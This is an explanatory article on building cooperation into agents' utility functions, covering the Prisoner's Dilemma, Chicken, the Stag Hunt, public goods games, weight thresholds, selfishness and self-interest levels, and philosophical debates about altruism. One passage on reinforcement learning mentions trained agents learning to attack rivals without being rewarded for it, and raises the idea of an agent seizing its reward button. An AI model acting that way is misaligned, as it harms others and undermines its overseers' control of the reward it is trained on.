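# Designing utility functions that make selfish agents cooperate, and telling that cooperation from self-interest

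## Selfishness, utility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory and artificial intelligence, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent is anything, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, that chooses its actions to make that number as high as it can. If the function counts only what the agent receives, the agent helps others only when doing so increases what it receives. A designer can change this by adding a term for what others receive. The agent still pursues only its own goal, but that goal now includes others' gains. Economists write such functions to describe people, and researchers in multi-agent learning, the branch of AI in which several programs learn side by side, write them to train software.

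### Utility and material payoff

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook *Multiagent Systems* (2009) defines a utility function as a mapping from states of the world to real numbers. An agent that does not know which state it will face compares its options by expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the results.

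The case for describing an agent's preferences by a single number rests on a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If an agent can rank any two outcomes, never ranks them in a circle, and meets a few further conditions on how it treats gambles, then there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whatever the agent prefers. The practical reason to rule out circular rankings is that a trader could exploit them. If an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, the trader can swap one for the next, charge a small fee each time, and leave the agent with what it started with and less money. The conditions don't restrict what the agent likes, so the theorem applies equally to a miser and a devoted nurse.

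Since utility can depend on anything, a separate term is useful for what an agent gets from the situation itself, such as money, or points in a game. This is its material payoff, written π. A selfish agent is one whose utility depends only on its own material payoff; in the simplest case U_i = π_i. An other-regarding term is any part of a utility function that depends on what happens to other agents. A common form with two agents is

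U_i = π_i + w·π_j

where w, the weight on others, is how much one unit of the other agent's payoff counts when one unit of one's own counts as 1. At w = 0 the agent is selfish.

Social welfare, the sum of all agents' material payoffs, is meaningful only if those payoffs are in a common unit. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that multiplying all of a player's utilities by 1,000 changes none of that player's choices, but may change which outcome has the highest total. The weight w also requires a common unit, because a weight of 0.5 on another agent's dollars becomes 0.005 if someone records that agent's payoff in cents.

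### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

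In the game version of the story, silence is "cooperating", confession is "defecting", and points replace the sentences. The four payoffs are traditionally called the temptation T for defecting on a cooperator, the reward R when both cooperate, the punishment P when both defect, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. This version has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

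| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents are selfish, A does better by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. An agent's best response to a given choice by the other is the action that gives it the most utility. Defecting is A's best response to both of B's choices, which makes it a dominant strategy, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. If A believes B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p, and defecting has 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. The difference is 1 + p, so the more confident A is that B will cooperate, the more A gains by defecting.

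B is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to cooperating would drop from 1 to 0. No other outcome in the table is a Nash equilibrium. If both agents cooperate, either can go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that agent can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

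Social welfare is 6 when both agents cooperate, 5 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Two selfish agents both defect, which gives the lowest total in the table. Each also does worse individually than if both had cooperated, getting 1 instead of 3. By cooperating, A loses 2 points if B cooperates and 1 point if B defects, while B gains 3 and 4 points respectively. A selfish A puts no value on B's gain, so it defects however small its loss is compared with that gain. These payoffs determine how large w must be for the gain to outweigh the loss.

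Talking beforehand does not help selfish agents cooperate in a single game, because a promise does not change the payoffs. Repeating the game can help. In early 1950, the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the players did not always defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash wrote to Flood and Dresher that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. Nash also saw that when the game has no known last round, cooperation can be part of an equilibrium, because each player can respond to a defection by defecting from then on.

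### Stag Hunt, Chicken and the public goods game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which each agent can gain by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual conditions for two agents. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (R > P), more than being exploited (R > S), and more than an even mix of exploiting and being exploited (2R > T + S; here, 6 against 5). *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) treats that last inequality as a group preference and the others as individual preferences. Finally, agents must have a reason to defect, which can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one (T > R), or fear, when defecting against a defector yields more than being exploited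 by one (P > S).

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. With greed alone the game is Chicken, and with fear alone it is the Stag Hunt, as *Fairness over Equality* (2026) sets out. The numbers below for those two games are the ones Leibo and colleagues use.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria between selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | both defect |
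| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | both cooperate, or both defect |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice if the other hunter does too, and worthless otherwise. With these payoffs, a selfish agent cooperates whenever it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, so the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

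Chicken, which some researchers call Snowdrift, is named after two drivers who speed towards each other. Swerving counts as cooperating. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both, so a selfish agent swerves if it thinks the other probably will not. The two games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma each have one more equilibrium, in which agents choose at random. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks the Prisoner's Dilemma as the hardest of the three for cooperation. The table supports this ranking, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game in which a selfish agent defects whatever it believes about the other.

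The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four agents each hold 10 points and may put any number of them into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. Only half a point comes back to an agent for each point it contributes, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. Each agent ends with 10 points if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone contributes everything. If three agents contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 25 and the others with 15 each.

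### Two meanings of "selfish"

People use "selfish" for two different properties of an agent, and much of the argument over whether altruism exists comes from confusing them.

"Selfish" can mean two things. The first is maximising one's own utility function, which every utility maximiser does by definition. Shoham and Leyton-Brown use "self-interested" in this sense, because an agent's own description of the states of the world it likes can include good things happening to others. The second is having a utility function that depends only on one's own material payoff. In what follows, "selfish" has only this narrower meaning.

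In the running game, an agent can maximise its own utility without maximising its material payoff. If A's utility function is U_A = π_B, A values only B's payoff. When B cooperates, B receives 3 if A cooperates and 0 if A defects. When B defects, B receives 5 if A cooperates and 1 if A defects. Cooperating is therefore A's dominant strategy. A maximises its own utility as strictly as any selfish agent does, yet when B defects, A gets a utility of 5, the highest possible in the game, and a material payoff of 0.

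Lichtenberg (2008), in *About Altruism*, writes that the claim that all altruism is really selfish usually starts from the observation that people who help others seem to get something back, at the very least the satisfaction of having their desire to help fulfilled. According to this argument, people act on their own desires, so someone who helps is satisfying a desire of their own. They are therefore seeking their own satisfaction, which makes them selfish.

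The mistake is to infer "seeking one's own satisfaction" from "satisfying one's own desire". Bishop Joseph Butler objected to this inference in 1726, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* collects later versions of his reply. The philosopher C. D. Broad granted that every impulse belongs to some self but denied that its object must be that self's happiness. Bernard Williams distinguished wanting one's desire satisfied, which is only wanting the desired thing to happen, from wanting a pleasant state for oneself. In the notation above, U_A is A's function, but π_A need not appear in it. The economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint about economic theory in a 1977 essay, *Rational fools*, arguing that if egoism is true by definition, it means only that people choose consistently.

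A defender of the claim can reply that all desire works like hunger. A hungry person wants food in order to feel full, and perhaps a generous person wants others to be happy in order to get a warm feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the counterexample of a parent who saves money so that young children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent will never learn whether the plan worked, so the parent cannot be seeking a feeling of satisfaction at its success.

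None of this proves that people are ever altruistic. Psychological egoism, the thesis that all human motives ultimately aim at one's own benefit, could be true. But it is an empirical claim that needs evidence about people, which the definition of utility doesn't provide.

An unselfish utility function does not guarantee cooperation. If two parents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and each parent's points go to their own child, both defect, even though neither is selfish or receives anything. The dilemma returns whenever the payoffs in the table represent what the players ultimately care about. To remove it, a designer has to include the other player's payoff in the utility function.

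### Reward and the policy it trains

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, reward plays the part of utility. The agent observes a state, acts, and receives a number. The designer writes the reward function, which sets this number for each state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in a given state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*), and a designer who wants an other-regarding agent can add other agents' rewards to that sum. But the trained policy can include behaviour that the reward function does not directly reward. In a game by Leibo and colleagues, agents earned 1 point per apple and nothing for knocking a rival out with a beam, yet they learned to use the beam often where apples were scarce.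 Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained agent need not value reward at all. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a robot rewarded for binning trash may come to aim at binned trash and have no interest in seizing the reward button. Turner's argument concerns one family of training methods, and Turner had not worked out how it applies to language models, which learn a great deal from text before such training begins. Even so, rewarding an agent for another's gain does not prove that the trained agent values that gain.

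### Three questions

If B sees A cooperate, there are several possible reasons. A's designer may have included a term for B's payoff in A's utility function, which is designed cooperation. A may instead be selfish and expect B to return the favour later, which is instrumental cooperation. Or the helpful action may simply be the best one for A, which makes B's gain a by-product. An agent can also have more than one motive. A driver who slows down near playing children may care about them and also fear prosecution, and a utility function can likewise include a term for each motive.

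These cases can look the same from the outside, but the agents behave differently when the payoffs change. Anyone who wants to make selfish agents cooperative therefore has three questions to answer. How does one build cooperation into a utility function, and how strong must the added term be? How can an observer who sees only behaviour recognise this kind of cooperation? Does it last when the incentives change?

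## How much weight on another's payoff makes cooperation rational

The simplest way to build cooperation into a utility function is to put a weight w on the other agent's material payoff, so that the agent maximises U_i = π_i + w·π_j. (A designer can instead add a fairness term or a fixed bonus for cooperating.) Cooperating is then rational when w times the other agent's gain from cooperation is at least the agent's own loss, so w must be at least the loss divided by the gain.

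### Two thresholds

Suppose that B cooperates in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. By cooperating too, A gives up T − R = 2 points, and B gets R − S = 3 points more. Cooperating is therefore a best response to a cooperator when

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

If B defects, A gives up only P − S = 1 point by cooperating, and B gets T − P = 4 points more. The condition is then

w ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) = 1/4.

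A needs a smaller w to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because when B defects, A gives up fewer points by cooperating and B gains more. The weight on B's points is the same however B behaves, so an agent with this utility function has no wish to punish anyone.

If A expects B to cooperate with probability p, A's expected loss from cooperating is 1 + p, and B's expected gain from A's cooperation is 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. Cooperating is rational for A if w is at least (1 + p)/(4 − p), which is about 0.43 when p is one half. The more confident A is that B will cooperate, the more weight A needs. An agent certain of B's cooperation is indifferent at w = 2/3, so a designer would set w slightly above 2/3, which is enough whatever A believes.

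The table gives both agents' utilities, A's first, when both have the same weight.

| | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 4.5, 4.5 | 5.1, 5.1 | 6, 6 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 5 | 3.5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 5, 2.5 | 5, 3.5 | 5, 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.7, 1.7 | 2, 2 |
| Equilibria without chance | both defect | one cooperates, the other defects | both cooperate | both cooperate |

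A lone defector's utility is 5 whatever the value of w, because the other agent gets 0 points. The utility of mutual cooperation rises with w and exceeds 5 when w is above 2/3. At w = 1, each agent's utility equals social welfare, so both agents rank the outcomes the same way.

### Weights that turn the game into Chicken

At weights between 1/4 and 2/3, an agent prefers to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates, as in the game of Chicken. At w = 0.5, if A expects B to defect, A cooperates because that gives it a utility of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for defecting. If B expects A to cooperate, B defects because that gives it 5, compared with 4.5 for cooperating, and neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

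In points, A gets 0 and B gets 5. Two selfish agents would get 1 point each, so social welfare has risen from 2 to 5, but A is worse off. A designer who gives both agents a moderate weight may therefore produce one agent that exploits the other, even though their utility functions are identical. Those functions don't determine which agent takes which role.

In another equilibrium, each player cooperates at random with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w). This probability rises from 0 at w = 1/4 to 1 at w = 2/3. At w = 0.5 it is 2/3, so both cooperate in four games out of nine, and each averages about 2.6 points.

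Different payoffs can change or remove this intermediate stage. If mutual defection paid 2 points instead of 1, both thresholds would be 2/3, and the agents would go straight from defecting to cooperating as the weight increased. If it paid 2.4, the threshold against a defector would rise to about 0.92, and weights between 2/3 and 0.92 would produce a Stag Hunt. To be sure of cooperation, a designer has to set the weight above the larger threshold.

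### The same weight in different units

Researchers write the other-regarding term in different ways, so the numbers they report are not directly comparable. With two agents, each of the following utility functions leads to the same choices as w = 2/3.

| What agent i maximises | Value equivalent to w = 2/3 |
|---|---|
| π_i + w·π_j | w = 2/3 |
| (1 − δ)·π_i + δ·π_j | δ = 0.4, the share on the other's payoff |
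| s·π_i + (1 − s)·π_j | s = 0.6, the share of its own reward the agent keeps |
| π_i + α·(π_i + π_j) | α = 2, the weight on social welfare |
| (1 − β)·π_i + β·(π_i + π_j)/2 | β = 0.8, the weight on average welfare |

Dividing each function by the number that multiplies π_i shows why. For example, 0.6π_i + 0.4π_j is 0.6 times (π_i + 2/3·π_j), and multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choices. With α = 2 the agent maximises 3π_i + 2π_j, which also gives π_j 2/3 the weight of π_i. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) prove the equivalence for four such formulas and any number of agents.

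The conversion matters because "0.5" can describe three different agents. A weight of w = 0.5 turns the running game into Chicken. With a share of δ = 0.5, the agent counts both payoffs equally (w = 1) and always cooperates. A welfare weight of α is equivalent to w = α/(1 + α), so α = 0.5 gives only w = 1/3, and w approaches 1 as α grows but never reaches it.

### The selfishness level of a game

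Apt and Schäfer use the welfare weight α to measure how strongly a game's incentives discourage cooperation. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible social welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium, counting only equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. In the running game, if the other agent cooperates, an agent gets a utility of 3 + 6α from cooperating and 5 + 5α from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 2, so the selfishness level is 2.

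A quicker way to find the selfishness level starts from an outcome with the highest social welfare. For each way an agent could profit by changing only its own choice, Apt and Schäfer divide the agent's gain by the resulting loss in social welfare, and call this ratio the appeal factor. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor. If several outcomes share the highest welfare, it is the lowest value that any of them gives, leaving out those from which an agent could profitably move to another of them on its own. In the running game, a defector gains 2 points and reduces the total from 6 to 5, so the appeal factor is 2/1 = 2. The threshold w = 2/3 comes from dividing the same gain by the other agent's loss of 3 points instead of the net loss of 1.

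Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, does not change the selfishness level. Adding a constant does change an older measure, the price of stability, which is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium between selfish agents. Here it is 6/2 = 3. If every payoff in the table rose by 10 points, the price of stability would fall to 26/22, or about 1.2, but the selfishness level would still be 2 because nobody's incentives would have changed.

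The price of stability and the selfishness level also measure different things. Raising the payoff of mutual defection from 1 to 2 halves the price of stability, because selfish agents now lose less by failing to cooperate. It doesn't change the selfishness level, because a player who defects from mutual cooperation still gains the same amount and reduces the pair's total payoff by the same amount. Apt and Schäfer prove that a game can combine any positive selfishness level with any price of stability above 1, so the size of the loss from selfishness doesn't indicate how much concern for others would prevent it.

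They also work out the level for games with more agents or more choices.

| Game | Selfishness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma with n agents, where cooperating costs c and gives b to every other agent | c/(b(n − 1) − c) | b = 3, c = 1: 0.5 for two agents, 0.04 for ten |
| Public goods game with n agents, where the organiser multiplies the pot by m | (1 − m/n)/(m − 1) | m = 2: 0.5 for four agents, 0.95 for forty |
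| Traveler's Dilemma with bonus b | (b − 1)/2 | 0.5 for a bonus of 2, 24.5 for a bonus of 50 |

In the four-agent public goods game described earlier, an agent that keeps its 10 points while the others contribute everything gains 5, and the total payoff falls from 80 to 70. The appeal factor is 5/10 = 0.5, equivalent to a weight of 1/3 on each other agent's payoff. With forty agents, an agent that keeps its 10 points loses only half a point from its own share, so it gains 9.5, while the total payoff still falls by 10.

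Adding agents therefore makes cooperation harder in the public goods game and easier in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public goods game, a contribution produces the same total benefit however many agents share it, so each extra agent shrinks the contributor's share. In the n-agent Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gives b to every other agent, so each extra agent increases the total benefit without the cooperator giving up anything more. Even in the public goods game, the selfishness level stays below 1 when the pot doubles contributions, so a weight of 1/2 on each other agent's payoff is enough for a group of any size. Apt and Schäfer note that the formula agrees with experiments on people, who contribute less in larger groups and more when the multiplier is higher.

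In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus a bonus b for the player who named it and minus b for the other. The pair's total is highest when both name 100, but if one does, the other does better by naming 99. Naming 99 instead of 100 raises that player's payoff by b − 1 and lowers the pair's total by 2, which gives the formula in the table. Selfish players have the same reason to undercut each other at every matching number above 2, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

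### Games with an infinite level

In some games, no finite α makes cooperation rational. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the Tragedy of the Commons, each agent takes a fraction of a shared resource, and each unit is worth 1 minus the total taken. Welfare is highest, at 1/4, when the total is one half. If two agents take a quarter each and one increases its share by a small amount d, that agent gains d/4 − d² and social welfare falls by d². The appeal factor, which is the agent's gain divided by the welfare loss, is 1/(4d) − 1. This is 24 when d is 0.01 and 249 when d is 0.001. It grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the selfishness level is infinite.

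This happens because welfare is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small step away from it barely lowers the group's total, while the agent that takes the step gains in proportion to the step's size. The arithmetic is almost the same in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Bertrand competition, in which two firms set prices, has an infinite level for a related reason. A firm that undercuts its rival by a penny takes the whole market, while the two firms' combined profit hardly changes.

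Apt and Schäfer interpret the infinite level to mean that no amount of involvement in social welfare will lead the agents to the optimum. This is correct for any finite α, but it understates what other-regarding utility can achieve. An infinite α corresponds to w = 1, at which the optimum is an equilibrium. Lower weights can still prevent most of the welfare loss, which an infinite selfishness level does not rule out. When two agents share the commons and both have weight w, each takes 1/(3 + w) in equilibrium. Selfish agents then achieve 89% of the highest possible welfare, agents with w = 0.5 achieve 98%, and agents with w = 0.9 achieve 99.9%. With ten agents, the figures are 33%, 92% and 99.8%.

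Cournot competition also shows that the result depends on whose payoffs the utility function includes. "Social welfare" in that game is the sum of the firms' profits, which is highest when they restrict output and charge more than competing firms would. Firms that cared about one another's profits but not about their customers would behave like a cartel.

### Making cooperation a dominant strategy

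The selfishness level requires only that some equilibrium be best for the group, and agents may end up in a different one. In the Traveler's Dilemma with a bonus of 2, for example, a welfare weight α of 0.5 makes it an equilibrium for both players to name 100, but both naming 2 remains an equilibrium at every finite α. A player who raises its number alone from 2 loses an amount equal to the bonus, and the other player gains the same amount. Total welfare does not change, so no weight on it can make up for the player's own loss.

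Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter definition that requires every equilibrium to be best for the group, but found that it often gives an infinite value. For example, if two agents each get 1 point when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium at any α, because neither can raise the total alone.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead require cooperation to be a dominant strategy, so that an agent cooperates whatever it expects the others to do. Their measure, the symmetrical self-interest level, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while meeting this requirement, when all agents divide the rest equally among the others. A high value means that a little concern for others is enough. The next table compares this measure with the selfishness level in the two-agent games described earlier and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and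 colleagues use, where the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5.

| Game | Lowest w against a cooperator | Lowest w against a defector | Selfishness level | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 5 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Chicken | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.67 |

For the running game the two measures give the same weight, because an agent with enough concern to cooperate with a cooperator has more than enough to cooperate with a defector. They differ in the Stag Hunt, where the selfishness level is 0 because selfish hunters who trust each other already hunt the stag. For hunting the stag to be dominant, each hunter must put a weight of at least 1/2 on the other's payoff, so that it would hunt the stag even if it expected the other to chase a hare. In this game, a designer needs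 to add concern for the other's payoff only if the agents can't be relied on to trust each other, and should then use the stricter measure, dominance.

In groups of more than two, how much of its reward an agent can keep while cooperation stays rational can depend on who receives the rest. Willis and colleagues compare two Prisoner's Dilemmas with three agents. In both, an agent can defect to earn 1 point or cooperate to produce 3 points for others. In one game the two other agents share the 3 points, and in the other all 3 go to the next agent in a circle. If agents must give equal shares of their reward to the other two, each can keep at most 60% in either game. If the shares can differ, agents in the circle can keep 75% and pass the remaining quarter to the one agent whose cooperation benefits them, but the limit in the first game stays at 60%. Willis and colleagues call the limit with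 flexible shares the general self-interest level and compute it with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value under linear constraints.

As the group grows, the share of reward that agents can keep under equal treatment falls towards zero. With 100 agents it is about 3%, while agents in the circle can still keep 75%. The weight on each other agent is 1/3 in all of these cases, so the 3% does not indicate near-total selflessness. The share falls because agents who redistribute a fixed reward have to split it among more recipients. For a designer who writes a utility function, the relevant number is the weight per agent, which stays the same. The share matters when a contract requires agents to transfer real rewards to one another.

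Willis and colleagues criticise the selfishness level for not explaining where the added reward comes from. Apt and Schäfer's paper contains a partial answer, which is to scale the modified utilities down until they add up to the original welfare. In the running game, each agent's scaled utility at α = 2 is 0.6π_i + 0.4π_j, so each agent keeps 60% of its own points and receives 40% of the other's, and no extra points are needed.

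Sometimes the best outcome cannot be made dominant if every agent keeps the same share of its reward. Willis and colleagues describe a three-agent game in which welfare is highest when exactly two agents cooperate. If each agent keeps 60% of its reward, all three ways of choosing the two cooperators are equilibria, but identical agents cannot tell which of them should defect. They need either unequal shares or a signal that assigns the roles. With unequal shares, the agents first pick one of the three outcomes, and some can keep only 3/11 of their reward.

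### Solving the dilemma or replacing it

Each of these results comes from converting a table of material payoffs into a table of utilities. One objection is that this replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of solving it, because game theorists mean the numbers in a payoff table to cover everything the players care about, including each other. On that reading, two agents with w = 0.7 were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They were playing the game in the third column of the first table, where cooperating is dominant.

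The game theorist Ken Binmore has argued this for decades. Lehtinen (2011) explains in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that Binmore separates modelling a game (writing down what the players want and can do) from analysing it (working out what they will choose). Sympathy belongs in the model, so a theorist who has fixed the payoffs may not bring it in afterwards to argue that the players would cooperate. If they do cooperate, Binmore concludes that the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) calls the analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial and the attempts to refute it fallacious.

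Lehtinen agrees that payoffs should include every motive, and that a rational player whose payoffs really are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma will defect. But Lehtinen rejects Binmore's further claim that payoffs are just a record of what players choose, which would make it true by definition that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect. Lehtinen argues that a player chooses only a strategy, never an outcome, so choices in the game cannot reveal how the player ranks all the outcomes. An irrational player could also cooperate in a genuine Prisoner's Dilemma.

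Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that the usual story about prisoners obscures the dilemma because the people who hear it are not selfish. Most would rather see both prisoners treated leniently than go free while a partner serves three years, so years in prison do not represent what they want. Yudkowsky instead has humans play against a machine that cares only about how many paperclips its universe contains. Both want a substance that can cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. If both cooperate, 2 billion people live and the machine gains 2 paperclips. If only the humans defect, 3 billion live and it gains none. If only the machine defects, nobody lives and it gains 3. If both defect, 1 billion live and it gains 1. Readers now prefer to defect if the machine cooperates, yet both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Adding the machine's paperclips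 to the humans' utility would miss the point of the example, because the humans have no reason to value them.

The objection is right that no value of the term w could show that cooperating is rational for a selfish agent in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also right that the method works only if someone can write the agents' utility functions, and in Yudkowsky's example nobody can rewrite the machine's.

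A designer can reply that the aim was to improve the outcome, not to prove selfish cooperation rational. Raising w leaves the available actions and the points for each outcome unchanged, but two agents with w = 0 end with 1 point each, while two with w = 0.7 end with 3 each. If the points are money or food, that improvement is real whatever a theorist calls the new game. Binmore's distinction also describes the designer's job quite well. An economist who models people has to find out what they already want, whereas a software designer decides which utilities go in the table before anyone analyses the game.

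This reply works for a given game and weight, but a fixed weight does not protect agents from every dilemma. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay worked backwards from the utilities to the points that produce them. Suppose two agents care half as much about each other as about themselves. If a lone defector gets 10 points, mutual cooperators get 3 each, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets −5, the agents' utilities are in the proportions 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they face a true Prisoner's Dilemma. One can construct such a table for any weight w below 1, but not for w = 1, because the two agents then value every outcome equally and a lone defector cannot be better off than its partner. Tilley argues more generally, in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, that altruists can face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own, but also describes a special kind of altruism that prevents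 it. A designer therefore has to choose w for the range of payoffs the agents will meet, including higher values of the temptation T.

Amartya Sen gave a different answer to the claim that a person's payoffs already contain everything. He argued that people can have one ranking of outcomes and act on another. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, describes Sen's view that players who follow a moral rule, and so act as if they had a different ranking, do better by their true preferences than players who act on those preferences directly. In the running game, two selfish agents that follow their own ranking get 1 point each. If both instead choose as if w were 0.7, they cooperate and get 3 each, which is better by their original selfish ranking.

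Binmore would include Sen's motives in the payoffs, like any other motives. This gives the correct prediction, but a single table of utilities at w = 0.7 omits the comparison between 3 points and 1, which is the reason for adopting the rule. Sen's argument needs both the ranking by material payoff and the ranking by utility. The designer of an agent can easily keep the two separate, having written the utility function U and knowing the material payoff π.

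Sen's argument has a weakness when applied to people. If A's true preferences are selfish and A expects B to follow the rule, A gets 5 points by breaking it and 3 by following it. The rule benefits the pair, but each of them would still gain by breaking it, so something has to make them follow it. An agent that ranks outcomes only by U with w = 0.7 has no such temptation, because it values mutual cooperation at 5.1 but values getting 5 points while B gets none at only 5. A selfish owner choosing which utility function to install is still tempted, and would like the other agent to have a weight of 0.7 and their own agent to have a weight of 0.

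## Other ways to reward helping, and how they go wrong

A designer can replace the weight w with a different term if they cannot measure both agents' payoffs in the same unit, or if they want agents to care about something other than points. Economists have studied a fixed bonus k for the act of cooperating, a dislike of unequal payoffs, and concern for the other agent's utility instead of its payoff. The table gives A's utility in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example under each of these, where e is how much A dislikes being behind, g is how much A dislikes being ahead, and a is the weight on B's utility.

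| | Selfish | Bonus k | Dislike of inequality | Weight a on B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 + k | 3 | 3/(1 − a) |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | k | −5e | 5a/(1 − a²) |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 − 5g | 5/(1 − a²) |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/(1 − a) |

### A fixed bonus

A bonus makes up for what A loses by cooperating, whatever B does, if

k ≥ max(T − R, P − S) = 2.

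An agent that expects B to cooperate with probability p needs a bonus of at least 1 + p to cooperate itself. Bonuses between 1 and 2 turn the game into Chicken, just as weights between 1/4 and 2/3 do, so one agent may again exploit the other.

In 1990 the economist James Andreoni used the phrase "warm-glow giving" for the human version of this motive, the satisfaction people get from giving itself. A designer who uses a bonus has to recognise the helpful act but not measure what B gets from it. But B's payoff then plays no part in A's decision. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, accepts a fixed bonus as plausible in some circumstances but objects that it leaves out any benefit a player gets from others' welfare.

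This omission can leave every agent worse off. If the organiser of the four-agent public goods game halves the pot instead of doubling it, an agent that contributes a point gets back an eighth of a point, and the group loses half a point. With a bonus of 1 for each point contributed, all four agents still give everything, and each ends with 5 points instead of 10. Agents with any weight w up to 1 would keep their points.

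Agents that get a bonus for helping also compete to be the one who helps. If either of two agents can give up 1 point to press a button that gives a third agent 3 points, and a second press adds nothing, a bonus of 2 makes both of them press. The second press wastes a point. An agent that valued the third agent's payoff would not press if it knew the other agent already had. The bonus also stays the same size when the payoffs change, which affects how long the cooperation lasts.

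### A dislike of inequality

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, later built learning agents on it. For n agents, the formula is

U_i = π_i − e/(n − 1) · Σ max(π_j − π_i, 0) − g/(n − 1) · Σ max(π_i − π_j, 0)

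where each sum runs over all the other agents. The first sum adds up how far i is behind those who have more, and the second how far i is ahead of those who have less. Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as simple models of envy and guilt. (Fehr and Schmidt write α for e and β for g.)

With two agents, the formula puts a positive weight on the other's payoff when an agent is ahead and a negative weight when it is behind. An agent that is ahead maximises (1 − g)·π_i + g·π_j, which is equivalent to w = g/(1 − g). An agent that is behind maximises (1 + e)·π_i − e·π_j, so it would prefer the other to have less.

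If both agents in the running game cooperate, an agent that switches to defecting gets 5 points but is 5 points ahead, so its utility is 5 − 5g. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when this is no more than 3, which requires

g ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) = 2/5 = 0.4.

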